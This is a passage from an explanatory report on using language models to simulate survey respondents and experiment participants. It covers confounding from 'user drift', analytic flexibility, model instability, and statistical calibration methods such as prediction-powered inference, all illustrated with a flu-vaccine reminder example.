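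Building a twin also costs money. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Pew Research Center pays members of its panel an average of $11 per survey, so $60 would pay one person to take five surveys. Leaving recruitment costs aside, a twin saves money only if the agency has many more questions than five surveys would cover, and those questions are close to the ones the person has answered.

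### Questions that need more than an average

| The agency's question | What the simulation has to reproduce |
|---|---|
| Which of ten reminders works best overall? | The order of the average effects |
| How many people does the human test need? | The size of the effect and the spread of answers |
| How many people will the reminder put off? | The whole distribution, including rare answers |
| Does it work less well for people on low incomes? | The effect within each group |
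| Do people who distrust the government also avoid vaccines? | The association between answers |
| Which patients should a nurse telephone? | The order of individuals |

Simulating an average persona can work only for the first question, because inflating every effect equally does not change their order. The order can still be wrong if one reminder works on a minority that the simulation has left out.

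A short human pilot can answer the second question. With answers from 50 people, the agency can estimate the standard deviation to within about 10 percent and use that estimate instead of the simulated spread. The pilot would be too small to replace the simulated effect, so the agency would do better to plan for the smallest effect that would justify sending the reminder.

Rare reactions are harder to simulate. If 4 percent of people find the message "A dose is reserved for you" presumptuous and decide against the vaccine, a survey of 500 people will include about 20 of them. A simulation that gives every persona its most likely answer will include none, however many personas it has. Leaving these people out matters even more when simulated people talk to one another, because nobody will disagree.

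Simulations can exaggerate the associations between attitudes, which is a tempting error for researchers looking for patterns. Among the people whom Park and colleagues interviewed, the average association between two attitudes was 0.12, but it was 0.36 when models simulated those people from demographic information. Even with the richest prompts, the simulated association was nearly twice as strong as the real one. A sociologist using demographic simulation to study whether distrust of government goes with avoiding vaccines could therefore see a pattern three times as strong as the real one.

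## Whether changing a prompt is a clean experiment

When the flu agency randomly assigns 1,000 people to its two reminders, the extra sentence can't change who those people are or whether they got vaccinated last year. For a simulated participant, only the details in the prompt are fixed. The model fills in the rest of the person's past as it answers, with the message already in the prompt, so telling a simulated bus driver that a dose is reserved for him may lead the model to treat him as someone who gets vaccinated every year.

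Suppose half of the simulated participants who get the control message answer 6, like regular vaccinators, and the other half answer 3, like people who seldom get vaccinated. Their mean is 4.50. The extra sentence raises everyone's answer by 0.30, as it does among real people, but it also raises the share of regular vaccinators from 50 to 60 percent. The mean is now 0.6 × 6.3 + 0.4 × 3.3 = 5.10. The agency measures an effect of 0.60, but half of it comes from comparing different mixes of people. Statisticians call this confounding, and random assignment is meant to prevent it.

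### A price that changes more than the price

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the problem in a pricing experiment. The 2025 revision uses 40 supermarket products, each at eleven prices from zero to twice the regular price. For each product and price, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini 50 times whether a customer would buy, and they asked 991 Americans the same kind of question. People bought less as prices rose. The model's simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

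To find out why, they had the model fill in blanks in a description of the shopping trip: what the customer paid last time, what a rival brand costs, and how many days remain before the product expires. All three numbers went up with the price of the juice. That is reasonable for real shops, where expensive juice tends to be sold alongside other expensive juice. But in an experiment the researcher sets the price at random, and nothing else should change with it. If the juice goes from $4 to $8 and the model also raises the rival brand from $4 to $7, the juice costs the simulated customer only $1 more than the rival instead of $4 more, so the customer has much less reason to switch.

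Real respondents who see one product's price may also guess at the rival's price. But they remember roughly what they paid last time, and that memory can't depend on a price the researcher has just drawn at random.

*The Illusion of Intervention*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the general form. For a given persona, the average simulated answer to a message is

average answer = Σ P(kind of person | persona, message) × (average answer of that kind of person to the message)

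where the sum runs over everything the persona leaves open, such as vaccination history. In a randomised experiment the first factor is P(kind of person | persona), the same for both messages. In a simulation the message comes before the model has settled what kind of person is answering, so the factor can differ. The researchers call this "user drift" and conclude that a simulated experiment is an observational study by default.

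They measured drift by asking simulated people about things the treatment could not have changed, which epidemiologists call negative control outcomes. In their survey on immigration, 100 personas received one of two leading statements and then a question about, for example, their race or citizenship. The answers differed with the statement across the models they tested. They attribute this to the models' skill at inferring unstated context, which would mean that stronger models drift more. Their evidence for that is mixed, because the two smallest and oldest models hardly drifted in a test about films, but one of them drifted most in the survey.

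### Adding detail to the prompt

Stating what the model would otherwise fill in can reduce the problem but also introduce a new distortion. Gui and Toubia found that adding demographic details made the demand curve more realistic but did not fix it. In a test with a pack of Coca-Cola, they then fixed the rival product's price at $8.26, its own regular price. Simulated customers bought the Coca-Cola only when it cost that much or less. Real shoppers often don't notice what the rival costs, but mentioning it in the prompt made it the only thing that mattered, an exaggeration that psychologists call focalism.

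Adding more personal detail had a similar drawback. Gui and Toubia built personas for participants in the Twin-2K-500 panel, who had also answered the pricing questions, and added characteristics in twelve steps. With 14 demographic facts, the simulated purchase rates missed the human ones by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut this error to 9.7 points. The error then rose, reaching 20.3 points once the prompt also covered traits such as risk aversion, numeracy and environmental attitudes. Identifying the spending score as the best place to stop required the human answers.

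The DeepMind team also found that adding generic facts, such as region, income, education and marital status, at first increased drift in several models. Drift fell after the personas included answers to questions closely related to the treatment and outcome. The team collected those answers from simulated people in both conditions and gave each persona one at random, so that the added detail wouldn't favour either condition. This consistently reduced drift in the survey, but not always in conversations between simulated users and an AI assistant. Each reply in a conversation becomes part of the next prompt, so small differences can grow.

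### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia attribute the problem to prompts that can be read as two different questions. "This person has received a message that a dose is reserved" could refer to someone who got the message in the ordinary way. Many such people probably requested the dose, so perhaps 70 percent get vaccinated. It could also refer to someone the agency picked at random to receive the message, in which case the answer might be 31 percent. If the prompt is the same for both questions, a model has to give the same answer to both, so it will get at least one wrong however good it is.

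The proof is simple and correct, but it doesn't show that the researcher's question is the one the model gets wrong. A model trained to treat every such prompt as an experiment would answer the researcher's question correctly each time. Gui and Toubia's own results offer some support for this. When they trained GPT-4o mini on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth, with prompts that never mentioned an experiment, the average error fell from 53.2 points to 13.4.

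The researchers' preferred remedy is to describe the experiment's design in the prompt. Their revised prompt told the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer saw only one price. This reduced the error of every model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1 and more than 60 percent. The untrained GPT-4o mini's error fell from 53.2 to 39.7 points, which is still very poor, since someone who always predicted 50 percent could never miss by more than 50 points. For the trained model, describing the design in both training and testing reduced the error to 11.3 points. The description helped more when the researchers mixed irrelevant Amazon purchase records into the training data, where the error was 23.3 points without the description and 12.0 with it.

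The two prompts also gave the model different roles. The original told it that it was a customer, and the revised one that it was an expert in predicting customers, so part of the gain may come from asking for a forecast. Kong and colleagues described the design to GPT-4o but kept it in the participant's role, which helps separate the two effects. Without the description, the model produced the inverted U and wrote in its reasoning that a price of zero was probably a mistake. With the description, purchases started near 100 percent at the lowest prices and fell steadily to about 40 percent as prices rose. Describing the design can therefore correct at least the shape of a demand curve, even without asking for a forecast.

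The drawback is that the simulated participant is no longer blind to the design. Researchers normally hide the design from people in case they try to produce the expected result, though this precaution may matter less in human surveys than textbooks suggest. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson in which telling more than 12,000 participants the hypothesis did not alter the treatment effects.

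Language models are a different case, because their training data describe the famous studies and their results. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested three open-weight models on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant judges the length of lines after hearing several other people give the same wrong answer. About a third of real participants go along with the group, but no model came close to that rate with either prompt Bose used. When the prompt presented the task as routine, none of the models conformed. When it named the Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3 percent of trials, often after stating the correct answer, while the two Llama models stayed near zero.

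Gui and Toubia's prompt reveals much less than Bose's, because it gives a range of prices without naming a study or predicting a result. The flu agency would find this harder because it has only two reminders and can hardly describe the design without pointing to the sentence it is testing.

### How much the researcher can choose

After deciding what to disclose, a researcher must still choose the model, the wording, the facts in the persona, the temperature and the answer format. *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, a set of guidelines from the market research institute NIM, warns that even the order and labelling of the answers can bias results. Some choices introduce a confound. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a study that prompted simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and simulated Americans in English, so any difference between the groups could come from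 the culture or from the language of the prompt.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much such choices matter. He took 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and the other on their feelings about Black and white Americans. He then simulated them in 252 ways, combining nine models with different temperatures or reasoning settings, three amounts of demographic detail, and three ways of presenting the questions. The two scores correlated at 0.26 among the people, but anywhere from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated samples. With 85 participants per sample, chance alone would spread 252 correlations only from about −0.1 to 0.5.

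No single setting explained the spread. The most accurate set-up used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1, with extensive demographics and one question at a time. Cummins changed only the temperature:

| Temperature | Simulated correlation (people: 0.26) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

A set-up that did well on one criterion, such as ranking the participants, often did badly on another, such as matching the spread of answers. Newer models were no better overall.

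He next repeated Argyle and colleagues' third test, which compared the associations between survey answers in simulated and human data, on 500 of the original respondents. The original silicon sample's pattern of associations correlated with the human one at 0.72. Of 66 alternative set-ups, 53 produced enough answers to analyse, and their correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Researchers could therefore have published opposite conclusions by choosing different, reasonable set-ups.

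Neither study measured a treatment effect, so the ranges don't apply directly to the agency's reminder, but the danger of selecting a favourable result is the same. Suppose a message has no effect on people, and its simulated effect varies around zero across defensible set-ups, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. A researcher who tries 20 set-ups and reports the largest effect will report about 0.19 points on average, nearly two thirds of the reminder's 0.30-point effect among people.

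### Stable answers and accurate ones

A simulation can give the same result every time and still be inaccurate. If it returned an effect of 0.60 every week and the human effect were 0.30, it would be wrong every week. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research network's blog, describes a study by Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr that measured stability and accuracy separately. They ran a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with three samples of people and 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and compared 123 variables.

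The human samples passed the consistency test across waves at a rate of 0.87. Asking a model for a whole batch of respondents in one prompt gave a pass rate of 0.59. Building respondents up one after another gave 0.75, and first creating a varied set of personas and then expanding it into a larger sample gave 0.86. The better procedures improved agreement with people much less, and that agreement averaged below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions.

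Demographics and broad preferences were the most stable. Product perceptions and relationships between variables, which are usually why researchers run such surveys, were much less stable. Three weeks is also a short time to look for change.

### Models that change or disappear

A company can change a model without changing its name. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites findings that OpenAI's models may change even within one version, and Bisbee and colleagues got different results when they ran the same prompt three months apart. A company can also withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-3 models used in the early studies.

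If a second team tries to replicate a study by running the same prompt a year later and gets a different effect, it can't tell whether the original result was a fluke or the model has changed. Gui and Toubia requested a dated snapshot of GPT-4o mini, which solves the problem for as long as OpenAI offers that snapshot. Once OpenAI withdraws it, others can still check the analysis if every simulated answer was published, but they can't try a different wording or add a negative control.

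Open-weight models avoid this, because researchers can store a copy. They may also be steadier. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports that Barrie, Palmer and Spirling found more variation from run to run in models than in human coders, except for a copy of Llama on the researchers' own machines. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that open models often lag behind the best proprietary ones, but the lag may matter little in this kind of work. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), which simulated 14 experiments from the Many Labs replication project, open models did about as well as GPT-4o at identifying which findings replicate.

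### Studies with people are not perfectly clean either

Defenders of simulation can fairly say that survey researchers have long struggled with question wording, and that psychologists knew flexible analysis increases false positives well before language models existed. Human results also vary when the instructions stay the same. When two American laboratories repeated the queueing experiment that Kong and colleagues simulated, one effect that originally had a coefficient of 0.85 came out at 0.69 in Michigan and 0.22 in South Carolina.

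Cummins's data support the defence too. He repeatedly split his 85 people in two and used one half to predict the correlation between the questionnaires in the other. The median error was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.26 for simulated samples. In 99.7 percent of the splits, at least one simulated set-up beat the human half, but that is only useful to someone who knows in advance which one it will be. The set-ups that beat the human half most often gave the model little or no demographic information, which is odd for a method that relies on personas.

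Preregistration and sensitivity tests, the usual safeguards against flexible analysis, also apply to simulations. Preregistering the prompt is meant to stop researchers from choosing it after seeing the results, but a simulation takes minutes, so a researcher can try a hundred prompts and then preregister the one that gave the result they wanted. Sensitivity tests are harder to game than preregistration, and they are much cheaper with simulations than with people. A researcher can run every defensible set-up and publish the whole range of effects, as Cummins recommends.

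He also recommends choosing the set-up on one part of the human data and testing it on the rest. When he tried this on his 85 people, the winning set-up matched the first half almost exactly, at 0.169 against 0.165. In the second half, the set-up gave −0.02 and the people gave 0.357, so a set-up chosen on a small human sample can fit only the noise in that sample. With the 500 survey respondents, the winner fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

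### What would show that a manipulation is clean enough

Realistic-looking answers won't show whether a reminder also changes who the model simulates, since Li and Ji found almost no link between realism and accurate treatment effects. A negative control is a more direct check. After each reminder, the agency could ask simulated people whether they got vaccinated last year, which the reminder can't have changed. If regular vaccinators answer 3 points higher than others, the shift in their share must stay below 0.05 / 3 ≈ 1.7 percentage points to keep the false part of the effect below 0.05 points. With 7,000 runs per message, the standard error of that shift is about 0.85 percentage points, so the agency could detect a shift of 1.7.

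A small number of runs would be misleading, because two groups of 30 runs differ by about 10 percentage points on average by chance alone when a yes-or-no trait splits evenly. The agency should therefore also send the same reminder to two simulated groups and measure how much they differ.

A negative control detects drift only in the trait it measures. In one of the DeepMind tests, on books, some models' answers to demographic questions barely changed, while the measured effect kept changing as the researchers added detail. The agency should therefore check that its effect stays stable when it adds relevant facts to the personas, paraphrases both messages, or switches to another defensible set-up. It could also add a sentence that should make no difference, such as the pharmacy's opening hours in a different format, and confirm that the simulated effect is close to zero.

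A model whose answers didn't depend on the reminders would pass all of these tests. The agency therefore also needs to test the model on a few manipulations that are known to work on people and a few that are known not to. The model's answers should show an effect only for the ones that work, with the same prompt and settings that the agency will use for the new reminder.

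## Correcting simulated results with a human sample

The flu agency can survey a few hundred people, measure how far the model's answers are from theirs, and subtract that difference from the simulated result. This approach, called statistical calibration, can turn a biased simulation into a valid estimate. But the agency then has to pay for human answers, which it hoped to avoid by simulating. The method is worthwhile only if the simulated answers add enough to what the agency would have learned from the human sample alone.

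### Two conditions for using simulated answers as they are

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, worked out when a researcher can use a model's output directly in an analysis. Most of their examples involve labelling texts, such as sorting bills in the US Congress by topic, but they extend the argument to simulated participants.

Their first condition, "no training leakage", concerns how researchers judge a model's accuracy. The model's average error on the studies they checked has to equal its average error on all the studies they want to simulate. This can fail if the studies they checked are more likely than the others to be in the training data. For each study of the relevant kind, it is enough that

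P(study in training data | researcher checks it) = P(study in training data)

Researchers can meet this condition by limiting their checks to studies newer than the model, or by drawing studies at random from a complete list, as Manning and Horton did with their 883,320 games. Telling the model to ignore later information doesn't work, since GPT-4o still completed 330 of 10,000 bill descriptions word for word after being told to do so.

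The second condition concerns the analysis itself. Statisticians define most quantities as the value that makes some average equal to zero. The population mean μ, for example, is the number for which E[Y − μ] = 0, where Y is a person's answer and E is the average over the population. Economists call such an equation a moment condition. To compare two groups, a researcher fits Y = a + bZ, where Z is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, so that b is the difference between them. The right a and b satisfy

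E[Y − a − bZ] = 0 and E[Z(Y − a − bZ)] = 0

A researcher who replaces Y with the simulated answer Ŷ will get the same a and b only if both averages stay the same, which requires

E[Ŷ − Y] = 0 and E[Z(Ŷ − Y)] = 0

The model's errors therefore must cancel out both across everyone and within the group where Z is 1. Researchers can't check this without human answers to the same questions. Hullman and colleagues add that researchers who could be sure the errors cancel out would no longer need the simulation.

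### How accurate answers produce a wrong coefficient

Suppose the agency asks people whether they intend to get vaccinated, and 50 percent of pensioners and 40 percent of younger adults say yes. With Z = 1 for pensioners, b is 0.10. A model predicts 90 percent of the answers correctly in both groups, but all its mistakes about pensioners are false yeses and all its mistakes about younger adults are false noes. The simulated shares are therefore 60 and 30 percent, and b is 0.30, three times the true value. If the two groups are the same size, the overall share is 45 percent in both the real and the simulated data, so comparing the totals would not reveal the error.

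In general, the simulated coefficient equals the true one plus the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on Z. Here the average error is +0.10 for pensioners and −0.10 for younger adults. The difference of 0.20 raises the coefficient from a true value of 0.10 to a simulated value of 0.30. This pattern is plausible because simulations often exaggerate differences between groups.

The same rule applies when Z marks the message a person received. The agency's simulation was 0.30 points too high for the control message and 0.60 too high for the treatment message, so it overstated the effect by 0.30. If it had been 0.60 too high for both messages, it would have described people's answers less accurately but estimated the effect exactly.

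Hullman and colleagues describe a computer simulation in which Naoki Egami and his co-authors measured how labeling errors affect an estimate. When the labels were 90 percent accurate, the estimate was off by roughly 30 percent, and 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. Ludwig and colleagues found a related problem in real data. They had five models label news headlines as good or bad for a company, using nine prompts, and then related the labels to the company's share price. The estimates changed in size, and sometimes in sign, with the model and the prompt.

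Hullman and colleagues use these results to criticise the validate-then-simulate approach, which they call heuristic validation. Good average accuracy can't rule out errors that are correlated with the variable of interest. In a sample of 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues collected, only one compared the model's predictions for new scenarios with human predictions. Better prompts and further training may reduce the errors, but they don't show how large the remaining errors are. Calibration assumes that the model makes errors and uses a human sample to measure them.

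### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose the agency wants to know how willing the public is to get vaccinated, on its scale from 1 to 7. It surveys 200 randomly chosen people, whose answers average 4.20. It also writes a persona for each of them and asks the model the same question, and the simulated answers average 4.60. It then simulates 10,000 other people from the same population, whose answers average 4.50.

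For the 200 people with both kinds of answer, the model is 0.40 too high. Subtracting that error from the large simulated average gives 4.50 − 0.40 = 4.10. The same calculation can start from the human average:

4.20 − (4.60 − 4.50) = 4.10

The model's answers are 0.10 higher for the 200 people in the survey than for the population, which suggests that the survey happened to reach people slightly keener than average. The estimate therefore moves down by 0.10.

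If the model predicts poorly, the agency should make only part of this adjustment. The general formula is

estimate = human mean − λ × (model mean on the human sample − model mean on the large sample)

where λ is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how much weight the simulated answers get. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, and a later version, PPI++, chooses λ from the data.

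The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however poor the model is. Both model means estimate the model's average answer for the population, so the difference between them is zero on average. If the model added two points to everyone's answer, both means would rise by two and the estimate would stay the same. This holds only if the agency draws the two groups from the same population, uses the same model and prompt for both, and keeps the 200 human answers out of the model's training data. The training data can still include material about similar surveys.

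The best λ is the one that gives the estimate the smallest variance. Let n be the number of people, N the number of additional simulated answers, σ_Y and σ_f the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and r the correlation between people's answers and the model's answers for the same people. The variance formula that Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, use can be written as

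variance = (σ_Y² − 2λrσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n + λ²σ_f² / N

The first term is the noise in the measured error, and the second is the noise in the large simulated average. The variance is smallest when λ = r × (σ_Y / σ_f) / (1 + n/N). Substituting this value gives

smallest variance = (σ_Y² / n) × [1 − r² / (1 + n/N)]

The part before the brackets is the variance of the human sample alone, and the part inside them is the simulation's contribution. With σ_Y = 2.0, σ_f = 1.0 and r = 0.35, the best λ is 0.35 × 2.0 / 1.02 ≈ 0.69, and the agency's estimate is 4.20 − 0.69 × 0.10 ≈ 4.13. The standard error falls from 0.141 to 0.133, the same as for a survey of 227 people, so the 10,000 simulated answers add as much precision as 27 more human ones.

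The table shows how the result depends on r. The last column uses λ = 1 and assumes that the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones.

| Correlation r | Standard error, best λ | Equivalent number of people, best λ | Equivalent number of people, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 0.141 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 0.139 | 208 (+4%) | 123 |
| 0.35 | 0.133 | 227 (+14%) | 152 |
| 0.7 | 0.102 | 385 (+92%) | 323 |

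More simulated answers can't make up for a low correlation. At r = 0.35, even an unlimited number would raise the equivalent sample only to 228. An agency that applies the full correction with a weak model gets a less precise estimate than if it had ignored the simulation.

### The gains so far

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) used this method to combine 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13 percent. By the formula for a mean, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the predicted and human decisions.

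Krsteski and colleagues reached nearly the same limit with much smaller samples. They took one question about the previous day's food intake from a US health survey and two opinion questions from Pew's panel, and set aside 100 people's answers to each. Four fairly small models simulated everyone else's answers, using four methods that ranged from plain demographic prompts to training on earlier survey answers. The simulated averages were off by 35 to 86 percent before correction, depending on the method, and the average error fell to between 3 and 5 percent with the best λ.

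Most of that improvement comes from the 100 people, since the simulated answers increased the effective sample size by only 1 to 14 percent. With λ fixed at 1, they reduced it by 14 to 73 percent. Krsteski and colleagues also found that a researcher with few human answers should use most of them for correction rather than for training the model.

These correlations may rise with better models, but the digital twins that Peng and colleagues built from over 500 answers per person reached only about 0.2, which would increase the effective sample size by 4 percent. In her blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman attributes the modest gains partly to noise in people's answers, which limits how well any model can predict them. If the same person's answers two weeks apart correlate at 0.6, a model that predicted everyone's usual answer exactly would correlate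 with a single answer at √0.6 ≈ 0.77, and could multiply the effective sample size by at most 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5. The gains so far are well below that limit, so noise can't be the only cause.

Noise also explains why correction works better for labelling texts, where trained readers mostly agree, than for simulating survey respondents. Ludwig and colleagues drew samples of 5,000 congressional bills and used human labels for only 250 bills in each. The corrected coefficients were reliably unbiased and, for every model and prompt they tried, closer to the truth on average than coefficients from the 250 human labels alone.

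### Other ways to make the correction

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and his co-authors developed, subtracts the measured error from the simulated average. For a simple random sample, this is the same as prediction-powered inference with λ = 1. The method also works when the agency deliberately surveys some groups at higher rates than others, as long as it knows each person's chance of selection. Suppose the model is 0.5 points too high for pensioners and 0.1 too high for younger adults, and a quarter of the population are pensioners. The average error is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the agency surveys pensioners at three times the rate of younger adults, they make up half of the sample and the unweighted error is 0.3. Weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of selection brings it back to 0.2.

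Plug-in bias correction changes the simulated answers. The researcher uses the human sample to predict the language model's error from people's characteristics, then subtracts the predicted error from each simulated answer. In this example, every simulated pensioner's answer would fall by 0.5 and every younger adult's by 0.1. The agency can reuse the corrected dataset, but the correction covers only the characteristics in the error model. If the language model's answers are a full point too high for pensioners who distrust the government and accurate for other pensioners, subtracting 0.5 from every pensioner's answer leaves the difference between the two groups still off by a full point.

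Experiments allow a simpler method. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can treat the model's prediction like any other background variable, without new statistical methods. The agency would ask the model how each real participant is likely to answer, then add the prediction to the regression that estimates the reminder's effect, as it might add age. One safe choice is the predicted answer to the control message, because that prediction can't depend on which message the person received.

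The regression estimates how much weight to give the prediction. If the prediction is useless, the weight shrinks towards zero and the estimate returns to the ordinary difference between groups, which Arbour and colleagues call a "do no harm" property. With a useful prediction, the variance falls to about 1 − r² times its original value. This is roughly what prediction-powered inference achieves with unlimited simulated answers, but the agency doesn't have to simulate anybody outside the study. A full correction with λ = 1 reduces the variance only if r is above 0.5, assuming that simulated and human answers are equally spread out.

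For yes-or-no outcomes, Arbour and colleagues recommend using a predicted probability rather than a single answer. A model that gives one patient a 30 percent chance of vaccination and another a 45 percent chance will often answer "no" for both, which hides the difference between them. Researchers can read the probability from the model's output where the developer allows it, or ask the model many times and average the answers.

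Arbour and colleagues tested the method on a survey megastudy with digital twins, a marketing email experiment and a large experiment on a technology platform. The gains were modest, and larger where the data included a lot of text. Where the data were already in tables, ordinary statistical models could match or beat the language model. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a related method improved precision in one setting by about as much as increasing the sample by nearly 50 percent, which would take a correlation of about 0.58.

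Random assignment doesn't prevent bias in an estimate that compares people with a model. Suppose each real participant has a digital twin who receives the other message, and the effect is estimated by averaging the differences between them, treatment minus control. With the agency's numbers, people who got the treatment message average 4.50, as do their twins after the control message, so the difference is 0. People who got the control message average 4.20 and their twins average 5.10 after the treatment message, a difference of 0.90. The overall estimate is 0.45, compared with a true effect of 0.30.

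*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) compares a family of estimators for experiments in which some participants answer and the rest have only predicted answers. It shows that these estimators can remain unbiased in finite samples while using the predictions to reduce variance. One version has each simulated person respond to both messages. If people who answer high after one message also tend to answer high after the other, much of the variation between people cancels out in the difference between their two answers.

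The software guide *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* includes an example with 200 invented participants and a true effect of 0.30. The participants alone give an estimate of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.13. Adding predictions for 1,000 more people gives 0.18 with a standard error of 0.10. Both confidence intervals contain the true effect. An unbiased method's estimates average out to the true effect over many studies, but any single estimate can be too high or too low, as these two are.

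### Correcting with old experiments

All these methods need people in the new study. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren developed a framework at Spotify for determining when data from people in past experiments are enough. It borrows from medicine, where researchers sometimes use a laboratory measurement as a quick stand-in, or surrogate, for a patient's eventual outcome. Here the surrogate is the model's answer, and the researcher uses past A/B tests to learn how to predict human behaviour from it.

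The method requires two conditions. One is surrogacy, which means that the model's answer S and the person's background X capture everything about the treatment Z that affects the human outcome Y, so that Y is independent of Z given S and X. Suppose the model rates two vaccination reminders equally for the same person, but only one contains a booking link, and people who get that reminder go to the pharmacy more often. The model's answer then misses a difference that affects the outcome, and no conversion can recover it, because the same S would have to become two different vaccination rates.

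Comparability requires the relationship between S, X and Y to be the same in the new experiment as in the old ones. If a simulated answer of 5 corresponded to a 40 percent vaccination rate last year, it has to do so this year too. A newspaper scare about side effects or an update to the model could change the relationship.

Researchers can partly test these conditions by fitting the conversion on some past experiments and checking its predictions against the human effects in others. In the Upworthy headline data, a straight-line conversion failed this test and more flexible ones passed. But passing shows only that the conversion worked for past treatments. Amazon's correction of its banner simulations also depended on comparability.

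The model's answers also vary randomly, so a single answer is a noisy measure of its typical answer, and this noise biases the estimated effect towards zero. Spotify's remedy is to ask the model several times for each person and average the answers. Averaging reduces the noise, but even infinitely many answers would not correct a failure of surrogacy or comparability.

### When the correction is worth paying for

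Hullman and colleagues raise the most practical objection, asking whether a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the model's bias reliably would be just as happy using those answers alone. With a small sample, the bias estimate is as noisy as the result it should improve. If the answers follow a bell curve and the simulated sample is very large, choosing λ from the same n people multiplies the variance by about (n − 2) / (n − 3). This adds half a percent to the variance with 200 people and about 6 percent with 20 people. The 6 percent increase is larger than the 4 percent a correlation of 0.2 would save.

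The same problem affects subgroups. If the 200 people include ten recent migrants, only those ten can show how wrong the model is about migrants, however many more the agency simulates. At r = 0.35, the corrected estimate would be about as precise as a survey of 11 migrants. Calibration doesn't help with groups that nobody can survey, such as people in 1975, because there is no human sample with which to correct the simulated answers. Simulating such groups is the use that advocates find most exciting.

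For a larger sample, the main question is cost. Van Loon and Kanopka's guide uses prices of $5 per human answer and one cent per prediction. In the agency's survey of 200 people, with r = 0.35, the first 1,000 simulated answers would add the equivalent of about 23 people, worth about $114, and would cost $12 including the predictions for the 200. The next 9,000 would cost $90 and add the equivalent of fewer than five people, worth about $23. The agency should therefore buy only the first 1,000, and even then the saving may not cover an analyst's time.

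Experiments offer larger savings. The agency needs about 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Adding a prediction that correlates with the outcome at r = 0.35 to the regression reduces that to about 614, so a test of two messages needs 172 fewer people and costs $860 less. A test of ten reminders and a control group needs about 950 fewer people and costs about $4,700 less. If each answer cost $200, as it might in a survey of surgeons, the test of two messages would cost over $34,000 less.

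Adjusting for ordinary background variables may achieve the same result at little or no cost. Arbour and colleagues cite a review of eight large social experiments in which this adjustment reduced the variance by a median of about 25 percent, twice the reduction from a prediction with r = 0.35. The agency could, for example, ask participants whether they got vaccinated last year. If the model's prediction is based mostly on that fact, the prediction will add little to a regression that already includes it. The language model is more likely to help when the background information is a long written answer or a medical note that ordinary regression can't easily use.

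Calibration also limits the harm from researchers' freedom to choose prompts. Ludwig and colleagues point out that once researchers correct against human data, they are estimating the same human quantity whichever prompt or model they use. Corrected estimates will still differ by chance, so the agency should choose the prompt before it sees the human answers.

The agency should also be careful about counting on the gain in advance. In a pilot with 100 people, a measured correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.17 to 0.51, and so with a gain of about 3 to 35 percent. If the agency recruits fewer people because it expects the larger gain, its study may be too small to detect the effect. Arbour and colleagues recommend routinely adjusting for predictions, since it takes little effort and does no harm. The agency can do this and still recruit the full 700 people per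 group, treating any extra precision as a bonus.

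## Simulated societies of interacting agents

Calibration requires people who have answered the same question as the model. The flu agency can't find such people if it wants to predict a whole town's behaviour over a winter, as residents discuss the reminder, repeat rumours about side effects and notice whether their neighbours get vaccinated. It could instead give each simulated resident a persona and a memory, let the residents exchange messages for many rounds, and count how many get vaccinated. Researchers use such simulations to study markets, polarisation and social norms, and usually call the participants "agents".

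When a program questions simulated participants one at a time, a mistake in simulating one bus driver affects only his answer. In a simulated town, his messages become part of his neighbours' prompts, so the mistake can spread. It is also harder to detect, because a survey of 1,000 real people provides 1,000 answers to compare with the simulation, while a real town provides only one outcome for a given winter.

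Many studies therefore look instead for a pattern known from human groups. He, Wallis and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, studied an online society of 33,299 chatbots and found that they formed communities around a common language. The 17,746 that mostly used English formed communities around similar posts. People also group with others like them, but the resemblance doesn't show whether the chatbots did so for the same reasons.

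### When variety decides the outcome

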